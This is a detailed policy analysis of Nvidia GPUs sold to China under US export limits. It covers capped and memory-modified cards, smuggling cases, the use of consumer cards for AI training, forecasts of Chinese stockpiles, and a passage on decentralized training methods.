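Few of these cards have reached customers yet. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027. One of Reuters' sources said buyers might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Bloomberg's sources expected about 1% of orders to arrive over the next few months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*.

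*中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) gives the most recent figures, citing the technology publication The Information. Orders from China total more than 10 million cards, and planned production is 6 million over the next one to two years. The orders probably overstate real demand, because buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. The figures also don't show whether Chinese customs will let the cards in.

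The design follows the same pattern as the gaming cards. The RTX PRO 5500 has 170 processing units, as many as the RTX 5090, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) gives its memory speed as 1.4 terabytes per second, just above the V2's and well below the RTX 5090D's. But it has 84 GB of memory, three and a half times as much as the V2 and slightly more than an H100. Nvidia has described US limits on arithmetic speed, memory speed and link speed, but none on the amount of memory, so it was free to add as much as it liked.

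More memory lets a company run much larger models on each card, and the three big buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference. The cards may also be useful for some training. In early tests, ByteDance and other Chinese companies reportedly found that they could connect large numbers of them to pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

### Does a fixed limit get stricter with time?

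Defenders of a fixed limit can argue that it doesn't matter much if the first card designed to comply is only slightly slower than the uncapped version. Uncapped cards keep improving while capped ones must stay under the same limit, so the gap should widen with every generation.

Measured by TPP, Nvidia's best gaming card for China has fallen further behind its best card elsewhere, from 11% in the RTX 4090 generation to 29% in the RTX 5090 generation. If the next flagship improves on the RTX 5090 by about 27%, as the RTX 5090 did on the RTX 4090, it will score around 8,500, and a version capped at 4,750 would be 44% behind. Peddie's workaround of buying more cards also gets more expensive. To match a given number of uncapped cards, a Chinese buyer needed 12% more RTX 4090Ds, but would need 41% more RTX 5090Ds and, on this projection, 79% more of the next card. All the extra cards need electricity,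 cooling and connections to the others.

The argument is weaker for anything the limit doesn't measure. The RTX 5090D has about the same TPP as the RTX 4090D but is much better at running AI models. Even the 5090D V2, which has slower memory than the original 5090D, can read a model a third faster than the RTX 4090D. Chinese buyers have fallen further behind buyers elsewhere, but the best card they can legally get has improved. Whether that counts as success depends on whether Washington wants to keep China behind or to keep it below some fixed level of capability.

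The gap also matters only to buyers who can't get anything better. Chinese companies turned down the RTX 6000D when they expected to get faster chips, then ordered millions of RTX PRO 5500s once they no longer expected to. China's own chipmakers can't yet make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting sales abroad because it could hardly meet demand at home. If Chinese production catches up, capped Nvidia cards will lose their appeal, and a stricter cap will achieve little.

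Finally, a performance limit can tighten over time only if officials leave it unchanged. The US government has kept the limit for gaming cards at 4,800 since 2023. It has been less consistent about data center chips, and since January 2026 it has been willing to consider licenses for chips that score more than four times as high.

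## Where do restricted gaming cards go, and how are they changed for AI work?

Some of the RTX 4090s in China end up in workshops that rebuild them for AI. Workers take the chip off its gaming board and solder it to another board with a server-style cooler. By early 2025 some were also doubling the memory, from 24 to 48 GB. Dealers advertise the rebuilt cards openly on Chinese shopping sites, but the size of the trade is hard to measure because most of the figures come from people who sell the cards.

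### The rush before the deadline

Sellers could still lawfully ship the RTX 4090 to China for a month after the new rule was announced, until it took effect on November 17, 2023. TechPowerUp's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* (2023) reports that Nvidia used that month to move a large stock of RTX 4090s, and of the AD102 chips used in them, into the country. Data Center Dynamics added that China's largest cloud companies were thought to have stockpiled as many Nvidia GPUs of all kinds as they could.

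Prices rose outside China too. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 in 2022. Wccftech's *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 "Gaming" GPUs* reported that it was selling for more than $2,000 shortly after the restriction took effect, and suggested that the shipments to China might be one reason. That is plausible, but high demand everywhere for server cards that use the same AD102 chip, such as Nvidia's L40S, may also have raised prices. The reports of a rush are all hedged, and they may come from the same few leaks.

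This stock was legal, whatever its size. TechPowerUp described the first conversions on November 24, a week after the deadline, so the converted cards had probably entered China lawfully. The early workshops are therefore good evidence that Chinese buyers wanted gaming cards for AI, but poor evidence of smuggling.

### A new board and a new cooler

The first detailed account came from a user of Baidu's Tieba forums who had visited a factory. Workers there were removing the GPU and memory chips from RTX 4090s and mounting them on a different circuit board with a blower cooler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*. At this stage the conversion changed only the cards' shape and cooling, and they kept their original 24 GB of memory.

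A card's thickness and cooling both matter in a server. A typical RTX 4090 is at least three slots thick, and its large fans blow much of the hot air back into the case. That works in a gaming PC with one card and plenty of space, but several of these cards packed side by side heat each other. A blower card is usually two slots thick and has a single fan that pushes air along the card and out the back of the machine. It is noisier, which is a problem for gamers but not in a data center.

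With blower coolers, a suitable server can hold eight RTX 4090s. The owner needs fewer machines and less floor space for the same number of cards, and more of the traffic between cards stays inside one machine, where it is faster than on an ordinary network. However, the conversion doesn't speed up the connection between cards inside the machine, which still runs through the slow PCIe slots.

Some cards did not need to be modified. Uniko's Hardware (2025), a Chinese-language site, noted that blower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 4090D already existed with the standard 24 GB of memory. The RTX 4090D was legal to sell in China, so a company could have filled a server with compact gaming cards without buying anything restricted.

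### Doubling the memory

The RTX 4090 has room for 12 memory chips of 2 GB each, all on one side of the board. Nvidia's professional cards often have memory on both sides, an arrangement called "clamshell", in which two memory chips share each connection to the GPU. A workshop that moves an RTX 4090's GPU to a clamshell board can fit 24 of the same chips, for 48 GB.

Because the memory chips share connections, the extra memory increases capacity but not speed. The card still reads about 1,008 GB per second, so it can read a full 24 GB about 42 times a second but a full 48 GB only about 21 times.

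The extra capacity is still valuable because it lets larger models fit on a single card. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 GB when each parameter is compressed to four bits. That is too large for an ordinary RTX 4090 but fits on the converted 48 GB card, which could then produce at most about 29 tokens per second for a single user, quick enough for a chatbot. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* recommended the converted card to technically skilled people on a budget who want to run such models at home.

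The gain for training from scratch is smaller, since the largest model one card can train grows only from about 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters. Developers need half as many cards for a model too large for one card, though, which reduces the traffic over those slow connections. Fine-tuning, or adjusting a model someone else has trained, benefits more. A common method leaves the original parameters compressed and unchanged and trains only a small set of added ones, so one 48 GB card can fine-tune a model far larger than it could train from scratch.

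Two teardowns confirm that these cards exist, but they differ on where the board design came from. A Russian YouTuber bought and took apart a blower version, and Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* compared its board to that of the older RTX 3090, which has memory on both sides. Uniko's Hardware studied disassembly videos on the Chinese site Bilibili and thought the layout was closer to the factory-made blower RTX 4090s, with ideas from the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's 48 GB workstation card. Uniko's Hardware also counted about three versions of the power circuitry, two of them very similar, and concluded that the design had gone through several rounds of development. That suggests organized manufacturing, since a repair shop modifying one card at a time would have little reason to keep redesigning the board.

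The conversion doesn't change the card's total processing performance (TPP), so the card becomes more useful for AI without moving closer to a legal limit. Nvidia intends customers who want 48 GB on this chip design to buy a workstation or server card, but the conversion lets them get it on a gaming card.

### Other cards

Workshops have done similar work on cards that were never restricted. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* mentioned an RTX 4080 with 32 GB of memory, twice the usual amount. TechPowerUp found an online shop selling the RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018, with its memory doubled from 11 to 22 GB. The seller promoted it as a budget alternative to the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 for running language models and fine-tuning image generators. When TechPowerUp looked, the shop had sold four of the cards and had three in stock.

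TweakTown also mentioned an RTX 4090D with 96 GB, which is harder to believe. Even a clamshell board for this GPU has room for only 24 memory chips, so each would need to hold 4 GB, twice as much as the chips on the 48 GB card.

The RTX 5090 has also gone through the first kind of conversion. 3DTested described production lines in China that move the card's GPU and memory to server-ready boards with blower coolers. The card was already a better starting point for AI than the RTX 4090 because its memory is larger and faster.

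### Prices and quantities

The table lists prices for converted cards, with two ordinary cards for comparison. Nearly all are asking prices, which don't show how many cards were sold or whether buyers paid the full amount.

| Card | Price | Market | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D, 24 GB, unmodified | 12,999 yuan ($1,828) | China, launch price | Peddie |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB, unmodified | over $2,000 | outside China, November 2023 | Wccftech |
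| RTX 4090, 48 GB, liquid-cooled | 25,999 yuan (about $3,600) | a shop on Taobao, March 2025 | Uniko's Hardware |
| RTX 4090, 48 GB, liquid-cooled | $3,400 | China | TweakTown |
| RTX 4090, 48 GB, blower | 370,000 rubles ($4,400) | Russia | Tom's Hardware |
| RTX 2080 Ti, 22 GB | $499 | online shop | TechPowerUp |

According to Uniko's Hardware, liquid cooling added 2,000 yuan to the price, so the 48 GB version without it cost about 24,000 yuan, 11,000 yuan more than an RTX 4090D at launch. Little of the difference seems to come from the new board. A Russian technician who explained the process to Tom's Hardware said the upgrade kit cost about $142, not counting the memory chips. The GPU and the memory are the expensive parts, and only the GPU can't be replaced with another supplier's part.

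These prices are weak evidence of whether the restriction made RTX 4090s scarcer in China. No official 48 GB version exists to compare them with, and the standard 24 GB card has become expensive elsewhere too. In May 2026, a price tracker on TweakTown's page showed a seller asking $3,840 for the standard card, more than TweakTown had reported for the 48 GB version in China.

There is even less evidence on quantities. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* gives the best-known figure, reporting that one factory converted more than 4,000 cards in December 2023. That number relies on the claim of a factory manager, who had an obvious interest in making the business look large. Photographs from Chinese social media show piles of RTX 4090s from at least six brands awaiting disassembly, which suggests this was more than a hobby, but they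 can't be used to work out a monthly total.

If the manager was right, one month's output of that factory had the arithmetic power of about 1,300 H100s by TPP, or about 670 by 16-bit training speed. Either would be a lot of computing power for one buyer, but the cards may have gone to hundreds. Multiplying the figure to estimate a year's output, or the output of a guessed number of factories, would be unwise because December 2023 came just after the rush to import cards and was probably unusually busy.

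### The Gamers Nexus investigation

The fullest inside account of the trade comes from Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews PC hardware. Its host, Steve Burke, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan with a small crew. The team released the results as a video in August 2025 and as an article, *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), that December.

The team recorded more than 12 hours of interviews with middlemen, traders who run their own companies, GPU users and academics. One professor insisted that a pile of now-restricted GPUs had been "legally obtained". The team also interviewed a Chinese national living in the United States who bought graphics cards there and supplied their chips to Chinese companies, in violation of US export law. One of the outlet's viewers met another smuggler, who tested GPUs in a Toyota Prius while driving around the western states.

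Gamers Nexus found independent repair shops that salvage GPUs and memory from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One technician considered it routine to remove a GPU and give it new solder contacts. Gamers Nexus was careful not to call these shops part of a black market. They repair electronics, some of which are under American export control.

Gamers Nexus likewise describes the whole trade as simply "a market" in China. The team detected no stigma around selling a restricted GPU there, and several people answered the same question with an idiom meaning "to turn a blind eye". An American regulator can therefore expect little help from local authorities. Beijing reportedly banned the RTX 5090D V2 in 2026, which complicates this, but it discourages Nvidia's products to help Chinese chipmakers, not to enforce American law.

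The investigation can't show how large the trade is. The team found its sources by asking each person for introductions to others, which works well for tracing a chain from smuggler to user but not for estimating a total. Gamers Nexus puts the market at billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers high-end AI GPUs in general, and a few large shipments of data center chips could account for most of it. The US Commerce Department didn't respond to the team's questions, so the investigation also lacks the government's view of how many cards get through.

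### The $300 million case

On October 1, 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, in a criminal case involving gaming cards. The indictment charges Lui with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent more than $300 million of restricted equipment to China in 2023 and 2024 without the required licenses. No court has ruled on these allegations.

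The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses Lui of smuggling "high-end computer servers" containing American GPUs. TweakTown's coverage, *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* (Connor, 2026), highlighted the two gaming cards, but the official $300 million total covers the servers, not the gaming cards alone.

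The one transaction with a published price also points to data center hardware. According to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), prosecutors say that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s would have cost less than $20,000 at the time, and the rest of the server could hardly have cost another $260,000. An alleged co-conspirator later wrote in an email that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

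Nvidia didn't start selling the RTX 5090 until January 2025, after the period of the alleged exports. It therefore can't have been inside servers that left the United States in 2023 or 2024, though the RTX 4090 could have been. The indictment might mention the RTX 5090 as an example of a controlled product, or in connection with something that happened later.

Neither the IANS account nor *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives a breakdown by type of GPU. IANS reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million between January and October 2024 as part of the alleged scheme, but that figure doesn't separate gaming cards from servers. Unless evidence at trial provides a breakdown, the share of gaming cards could be anything from almost nothing to a substantial minority, though the price of the 27 servers suggests the lower end.

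### Other prosecutions

Most of the other recent cases involve data center GPUs. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export, according to the Department of Justice. That November, the department announced a case against four people accused of illegally exporting A100s, H100s and H200s. Kovar mentions a case from earlier in 2026 in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion worth of servers.

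It is less clear whether a case from August 2025 involved gaming cards. Prosecutors accused two people who ran a small California company, ALX Solutions, of sending GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars to China between October 2022 and July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* does not name the GPU model, but it quotes a description of the chip as "designed specifically for AI applications", which fits a data center GPU better than a gaming card.

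Prosecutions cover only the shipments the government has caught and thought worth pursuing, so smuggling of gaming cards could be common even if few cases involve them. Investigators have limited time, and a server worth $281,000 is a more attractive target than a card worth $2,000. A thousand small sales of gaming cards could involve as much computing power as one large server case and never be prosecuted.

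### Leakage, and what buyers do with the cards

The RTX 5090 is better evidence of leakage than the RTX 4090. Every RTX 4090 in a Chinese workshop could have arrived before the 2023 deadline, and some of the cards that dealers sell as conversions may have begun as legal RTX 4090Ds. The RTX 5090 has always needed a license for export to China. If the production lines that 3DTested described were really converting RTX 5090s, the cards entered China either under a US license or in violation of export rules. Nvidia reported no approvals for such sales in early 2024, so a license is unlikely, though the government could have approved sales later. Some of the cards may instead have been RTX 5090Ds, which look much the same and were legal to sell in China for a few months.

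Not all converted cards add to China's computing power. The 48 GB card that the Russian YouTuber took apart had left China, and the shop selling refitted RTX 2080 Tis advertised in English. Some Chinese workshops evidently supply hobbyists and small companies abroad that can't afford Nvidia's professional cards, so even an accurate count of converted cards would overstate how many serve Chinese AI companies.

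The sellers' advertising and the hardware both suggest that buyers of the cards that stay mostly use them to run finished models, with some fine-tuning. Doubling the memory helps most with those tasks, and none of the conversions fixes the slow links between cards that limit them in large training runs. This use is inferred from what the cards do well, and a company with enough of them could still try to train on them. Even running finished models on them is a problem for Washington, because a Chinese company that moves its chatbot to converted RTX 4090s can use its H100s for training instead.

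## Could a large buyer use gaming cards in place of data center GPUs?

A rich enough buyer could train a large model on gaming cards, but by late 2026 doing so would probably no longer save money. In 2024, IAPS forecast that a determined Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, perhaps millions, over ten years. Since then the price of Nvidia's best gaming card has more than tripled, and Chinese companies have found other chips to buy.

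### Memory and links

A buyer can match a data center GPU's arithmetic speed by buying more gaming cards. It takes 4.7 RTX 5090s to match the 16-bit training speed of one H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Together, those 4.7 cards have slightly more memory than the H200 (151 GB against 141 GB) and can read it almost twice as fast.

Each gaming card has little memory, so a large model must be split among many of them. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16,000 GB for ordinary training. That would fill 500 RTX 5090s or 114 H200s, with no room left for the data being processed. Splitting a model among so many gaming cards sends heavy traffic through their slow PCIe slots. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a widely used training program spent about 70%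 of its time on communication when run on gaming cards.

Nvidia slows these links further in software. Recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other, even over PCIe, and have to pass it through the host computer, according to *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with such cards. Nvidia also offers direct data transfer between a GPU and the network only on data center GPUs. But the block on direct exchange between cards exists only in the driver, the software that operates the card. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the startup Tiny Corp. published a modified driver in June 2024 that removed the block on the RTX 4090.

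A skilled team at Tsinghua University in Beijing has since trained a model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on gaming cards (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Puro-2B*). Training took 17.6 days, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96. The team put eight cards in each server and joined the servers with a fast data center network. A modified driver raised the transfer speed between two cards in a server from 31.5 to 56 GB/s, close to the slot's limit of 64, and cut the delay from 14.3 microseconds to 0.4. A second software change more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards in three servers could combine their results.

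The Tsinghua team also divided the model to suit slow links. It gave each card a block of consecutive layers, so cards passed data on only at the boundaries between blocks. Developers often split each matrix multiplication among several GPUs instead, but those GPUs then have to exchange results within every layer.

Even so, each card worked more slowly in the larger group. The median speed per card fell 19%, from 238 trillion operations per second with 24 cards to 192 trillion with 96. Both runs processed the same number of examples per step, so each card in the larger group had less arithmetic to do between exchanges, and combining the results took up a larger share of the time. A larger run would normally use more examples per step, which helps, so the speed need not keep falling at that rate. But the model was tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model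 would train as smoothly on 100,000 of these cards.

Gaming cards are better suited to fine-tuning. Luo, Gao and colleagues kept the model in the host computer's memory and sent a few layers at a time to whichever card was free. With this method, a server with eight RTX 4090s ran at least 76% as fast as eight A800s, the data center GPUs that Nvidia once made for China, did with existing software. This comparison slightly overstates the gaming cards' relative performance, because the new method also made the A800s faster on large models. Still, the RTX 4090 server could fine-tune a model with 235 billion parameters by training only a small set of added parameters. Hardware like this is therefore useful to a company that wants to adapt other people's models.

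### Power and space

Gaming cards also take more room and electricity. Workshops in China can fit them with server-style coolers, but the buyer still needs several cards to replace each data center GPU. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts and an H200 up to 700, so the 4.7 cards that match one H200 draw up to about 2,700 watts.

The difference becomes serious at the scale of a modern training cluster. In ChinaTalk's two-part estimate of China's AI chip stock, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second article analyzes demand and assumes a dedicated training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents. Matching that cluster's 16-bit training speed would take about 600,000 RTX 5090s in about 75,000 servers. The cards alone would draw about 350 megawatts, compared with about 90 megawatts for 128,000 H200s. A buyer who can't get H200s may still accept the higher power use.

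### The driver license

Nvidia's current driver license, dated February 25, 2025, forbids "datacenter deployment" of the software for GeForce cards (its gaming brand) and allows the software only on cards the user owns. It also bars users from getting around technical limits in the software or modifying the parts of the driver that Nvidia supplies in finished form. A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the license and must destroy every copy of the software.

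Nvidia's GeForce license doesn't define a data center. Eight cards in a university's server room might or might not count, but 600,000 in a purpose-built hall surely would. Another version of the license made an exception for blockchain processing, which cryptocurrency miners do. That exception makes more sense if the data center clause exists to steer AI companies toward more expensive products than if Nvidia was worried about large halls of gaming cards.

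The license does affect honest users somewhat. Luo, Cui and colleagues said that because of it, the RTX 5090 had no widely available public rental market and they could not publish the details of their second software change, though they still made the change. A Chinese company that has already bought restricted cards through smugglers has even less reason to worry about a software license, and Nvidia would have to find the data center before it could object.

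### The price advantage

The argument for gaming cards has always been their lower price. In 2024, IAPS estimated that data center GPUs cost three to six times as much per unit of theoretical performance. That estimate still looked right at January 2026 prices, when *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) listed the RTX 5090 at $2,000 and the H100 at $25,000 or more. By October 2026, buyers usually had to pay more than $7,000 for an RTX 5090, according to TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026).

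The table divides these prices by total processing performance (TPP), and also by 16-bit training speed.

| Card and price | Price per unit of TPP | Price per trillion operations per second in 16-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 at $2,000 | $0.30 | $9.50 |
| RTX 5090 at $7,000 | $1.04 | $33 |
| H100 at $25,000 | $1.58 | $25 |

The gaming card's price advantage per unit of TPP has shrunk from 5.3 times to 1.5 times. For the same training speed, the H100 is now about a quarter cheaper. On these figures, the two break even when an RTX 5090 costs about $5,300. The table excludes the costs of servers, networking and electricity, which all favor the H100 because a buyer needs fewer H100s than gaming cards for the same work.

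The gaming card does worse against newer chips. Nvidia's B200, from the same generation as the RTX 5090, performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second in 16-bit training, nearly eleven times as many as the RTX 5090. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the B200, but it would have to cost more than about $75,000 before RTX 5090s at $7,000 each were cheaper for the same training speed.

Luo, Cui and colleagues reached a more favorable result, calculating that the RTX 5090 gives about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as the H200. But their figure for the RTX 5090, 31 cents an hour, is the cost of their own hardware and electricity spread over five years, while the $4.00 for the H200 is a public rental price, which has to cover the provider's profit and idle time. At 31 cents an hour each, enough RTX 5090s to match one H100 cost about $1.46 an hour, compared with 57 cents for a $25,000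 H100 that runs continuously for five years, before adding electricity and its share of a server. The cards may still have been the team's best choice, because it couldn't get Nvidia's newest data center chips.

Most Chinese buyers are in a similar position. They can't lawfully order an H100 at $25,000, so American prices are a poor guide to what they would save. It is also unclear whether gaming cards have been profitable for the Chinese data centers that tried them. TechRadar, citing DigiTimes Asia, wrote that some were removing 48 GB RTX 4090Ds from their racks and selling them, because a sale brought in money sooner than renting them out over three to five years.

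### What IAPS forecast in 2024

IAPS simulated three scenarios in which Chinese actors try to stockpile as many high-end gaming cards as they can through 2035. It also reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing.

In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if the controls on Chinese chipmaking worked and policy on gaming cards didn't change much. In the second scenario, the buyers spend heavily without this restraint and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called that implausible, because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale, and treated it as an upper limit. In the third, better enforcement restricts legal imports and pushes the buyers toward smugglers.

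A well-funded effort could assemble a supercomputer of hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly two-thirds. IAPS expected data center GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. It judged practical obstacles, such as drivers and the shape of the cards, to be manageable with substantial engineering, and the Tsinghua work supports that.

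Such a stockpile would have been enough to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would not have kept China level with the frontier. IAPS also thought the stockpile would probably amount to a fifth or less of the computing power available from chips made in China, so gaming cards looked like only a useful supplement.

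### How the forecast has held up

The claim about GPT-4 is easy to believe. Outside estimates usually say that model took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At the per-card speed the Tsinghua team got with 96 cards, 100,000 RTX 5090s would do that much computation in about 12 days. At half that speed, they would still finish in under a month.

But GPT-4 came out in 2023. Outside estimates put the training compute for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4's. Training it on the same 100,000 cards would take about ten months, again at an optimistic speed. IAPS wrote in 2024 that developers typically trained the most advanced models on tens of thousands of data center GPUs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, expects China to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs so that at least one of its companies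 can stay near the frontier.

Whether IAPS's forecast of a threefold speed gap in 2025 was accurate depends on which chips and measures are compared. An H100 has 2.4 times the TPP of an RTX 5090 but 4.7 times its 16-bit training speed. The RTX 5090 already trails the B200 by more than IAPS expected for 2035, though that gap may matter little to a Chinese buyer who can't get a B200.

IAPS's baseline also assumed that Chinese buyers could keep importing high-end cards legally. Legal imports of uncapped cards seem to have mostly stopped after the 2023 rule, so the current situation resembles the scenario with better enforcement. Some uncapped cards evidently still reach China. The Tsinghua team, for example, priced its servers in yuan, which suggests that its RTX 5090s are there.

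Something close to the "implausible" scenario began in the autumn of 2026, when three big Chinese companies ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, which are workstation cards rather than gaming cards. Each has a TPP below 4,800, so three million would provide at most the computing power of about 900,000 H100s. ChinaTalk made two estimates of China's entire stock, one from supply and one from demand, and both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

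Nvidia may never fill all the orders, but the buyers agreed to pay about $11,400 a card. That is at least $2.38 per unit of TPP, more than twice the current price per unit for an RTX 5090. The buyers evidently value things that TPP doesn't measure, such as 84 GB of memory and a legal supply in bulk, neither of which a gaming card offers.

IAPS warned that GPU makers might stop holding back the AI performance of their cheaper cards if selling those cards became their only way to earn money from Chinese AI companies.

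### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

IAPS expected demand for gaming cards to depend largely on China's own chips, which it thought would perform about as well as high-end gaming cards. Those chips have turned out better. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an assessment by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. An RTX 5090 reaches 21% of the H100's 16-bit training speed. Tom's Hardware places the newer Ascend 950PR between the H100 and the H200, though Huawei's figures partly rely on a number format that those Nvidia chips don't support.

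Huawei also addresses the problem of links with its CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 Ascend processors with optical connections so that they can work together on one model. Tom's Hardware reports that it uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. A company that collects gaming cards would also use a lot of power, but it wouldn't get the fast connections.

Huawei's weak point is supply. It planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as the year before, according to the Bloomberg report in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. If it met that target, and the DeepSeek figure is right, one year's production would equal about 360,000 H100s. Matching their training speed would take 1.7 million RTX 5090s. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported that Huawei had brought the training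 version of its next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

Gaming cards keep one advantage over Chinese chips: they run Nvidia's software. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. A company with years of code written for Nvidia hardware might prefer a weaker Nvidia card to a stronger chip that needs new software, at least for a while.

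A large buyer might also prefer smuggled H100s. The research group Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the computing power China had. Smugglers would have to move about 3 million RTX 5090s to supply as much training speed, so they have good reason to concentrate on servers.

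Washington may make both kinds of smuggling less attractive by allowing more legal sales. Under the 2026 policy on the H200, exports could reach 890,000 chips, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, equal in total TPP to 2.1 million RTX 5090s. But those chips may not arrive if Beijing keeps its AI companies from buying them. MIT researcher Del Sozzo (2026) calculated that proposed changes to the US rules could shrink the performance gap they create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Gaming cards are most useful to a Chinese buyer when all the other routes are blocked, which hasn't happened so far. It could if Washington withdrew the H200 licenses, caught more smugglers and controlled the workstation cards while Huawei was still short of chips. Epoch AI expects that shortage to last because it doubts that Huawei's plans and growing Chinese memory production can close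 the gap with Nvidia this decade.

### What IAPS recommended

IAPS advised the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep using marketing to distinguish data center chips from consumer chips for now, because chip designers can work around almost any technical definition and IAPS knew of none good enough to replace the marketing test. It also advised BIS to track where gaming cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI jobs, and to eventually adopt a technical test.

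In the meantime, BIS would refuse the license exception for blacklisted companies, their close affiliates, and gaming cards well suited to large AI jobs. This approach is flexible because officials can judge a card by what it can do without writing a formula in advance. It also does not affect most gamers.

Refusing exceptions would not let BIS stop the RTX PRO 5500 or the capped gaming cards, because those cards don't need exceptions. Under the current limits, the advice would cover a faster successor to the RTX 5090 but not a slower card with a great deal of memory, the kind the big Chinese companies ordered. To stop that kind of card, BIS would need to change what it measures or impose a separate requirement on Nvidia, as the government did with the H20.

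*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international system in which tamper-resistant processors on AI chips would prove how owners use the chips. Aarne and Petrie think that even these much stricter rules could probably exempt consumer GPUs, but they note the risk that someone could stockpile legal chips without such processors and build a powerful cluster from them. That would be an expensive way to cheat at today's prices, but a treaty exemption would have to remain safe if prices changed.

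IAPS recommended that Congress clarify that BIS can and must restrict high-end gaming cards if they threaten national security, and that it raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to the $223 million BIS had requested for 2025. It also urged GPU makers to refuse warranties and support for gaming cards that they suspect are in data centers in countries of concern. That would matter to a company running thousands of unmodified cards, but hardly to one that buys from workshops that take cards apart and solder them to new boards, since those cards are unlikely to have warranties anyway.

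IAPS also asked GPU makers to design gaming cards that differ more clearly from data center products. Nvidia showed with the RTX 5090D that it can cut a card's AI speed without hurting gaming performance much. Software locks are less dependable, and the Tsinghua team removed two of them. The larger difficulty is commercial, because Nvidia now has millions of orders from China for a card that isn't officially meant for data centers but appeals mainly because it works well in them.

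## What have volunteer networks trained, and on what hardware?

The largest language model trained by a volunteer network has 72.7 billion parameters, but the participants in that run used data center GPUs. Pluralis-8B, the best-documented run that admitted gaming cards, finished in June 2026 and produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Gaming cards probably supplied only about an eighth of its computing power. Each run used at most a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

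### Training separately and averaging the changes

Ordinary training on many computers is too slow over home connections because the computers have to exchange results after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take about 5,000 years.

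The usual remedy is a method called DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. One round works like this:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of batches, without contacting the others.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the starting parameters. The difference is its update.
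4. The participants exchange their updates and average them.
5. Everyone subtracts the average from the starting model, so they all have the same new model, and the next round begins.

For R participants with updates Δ₁ to Δ_R, the last two steps are:

new model = old model − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

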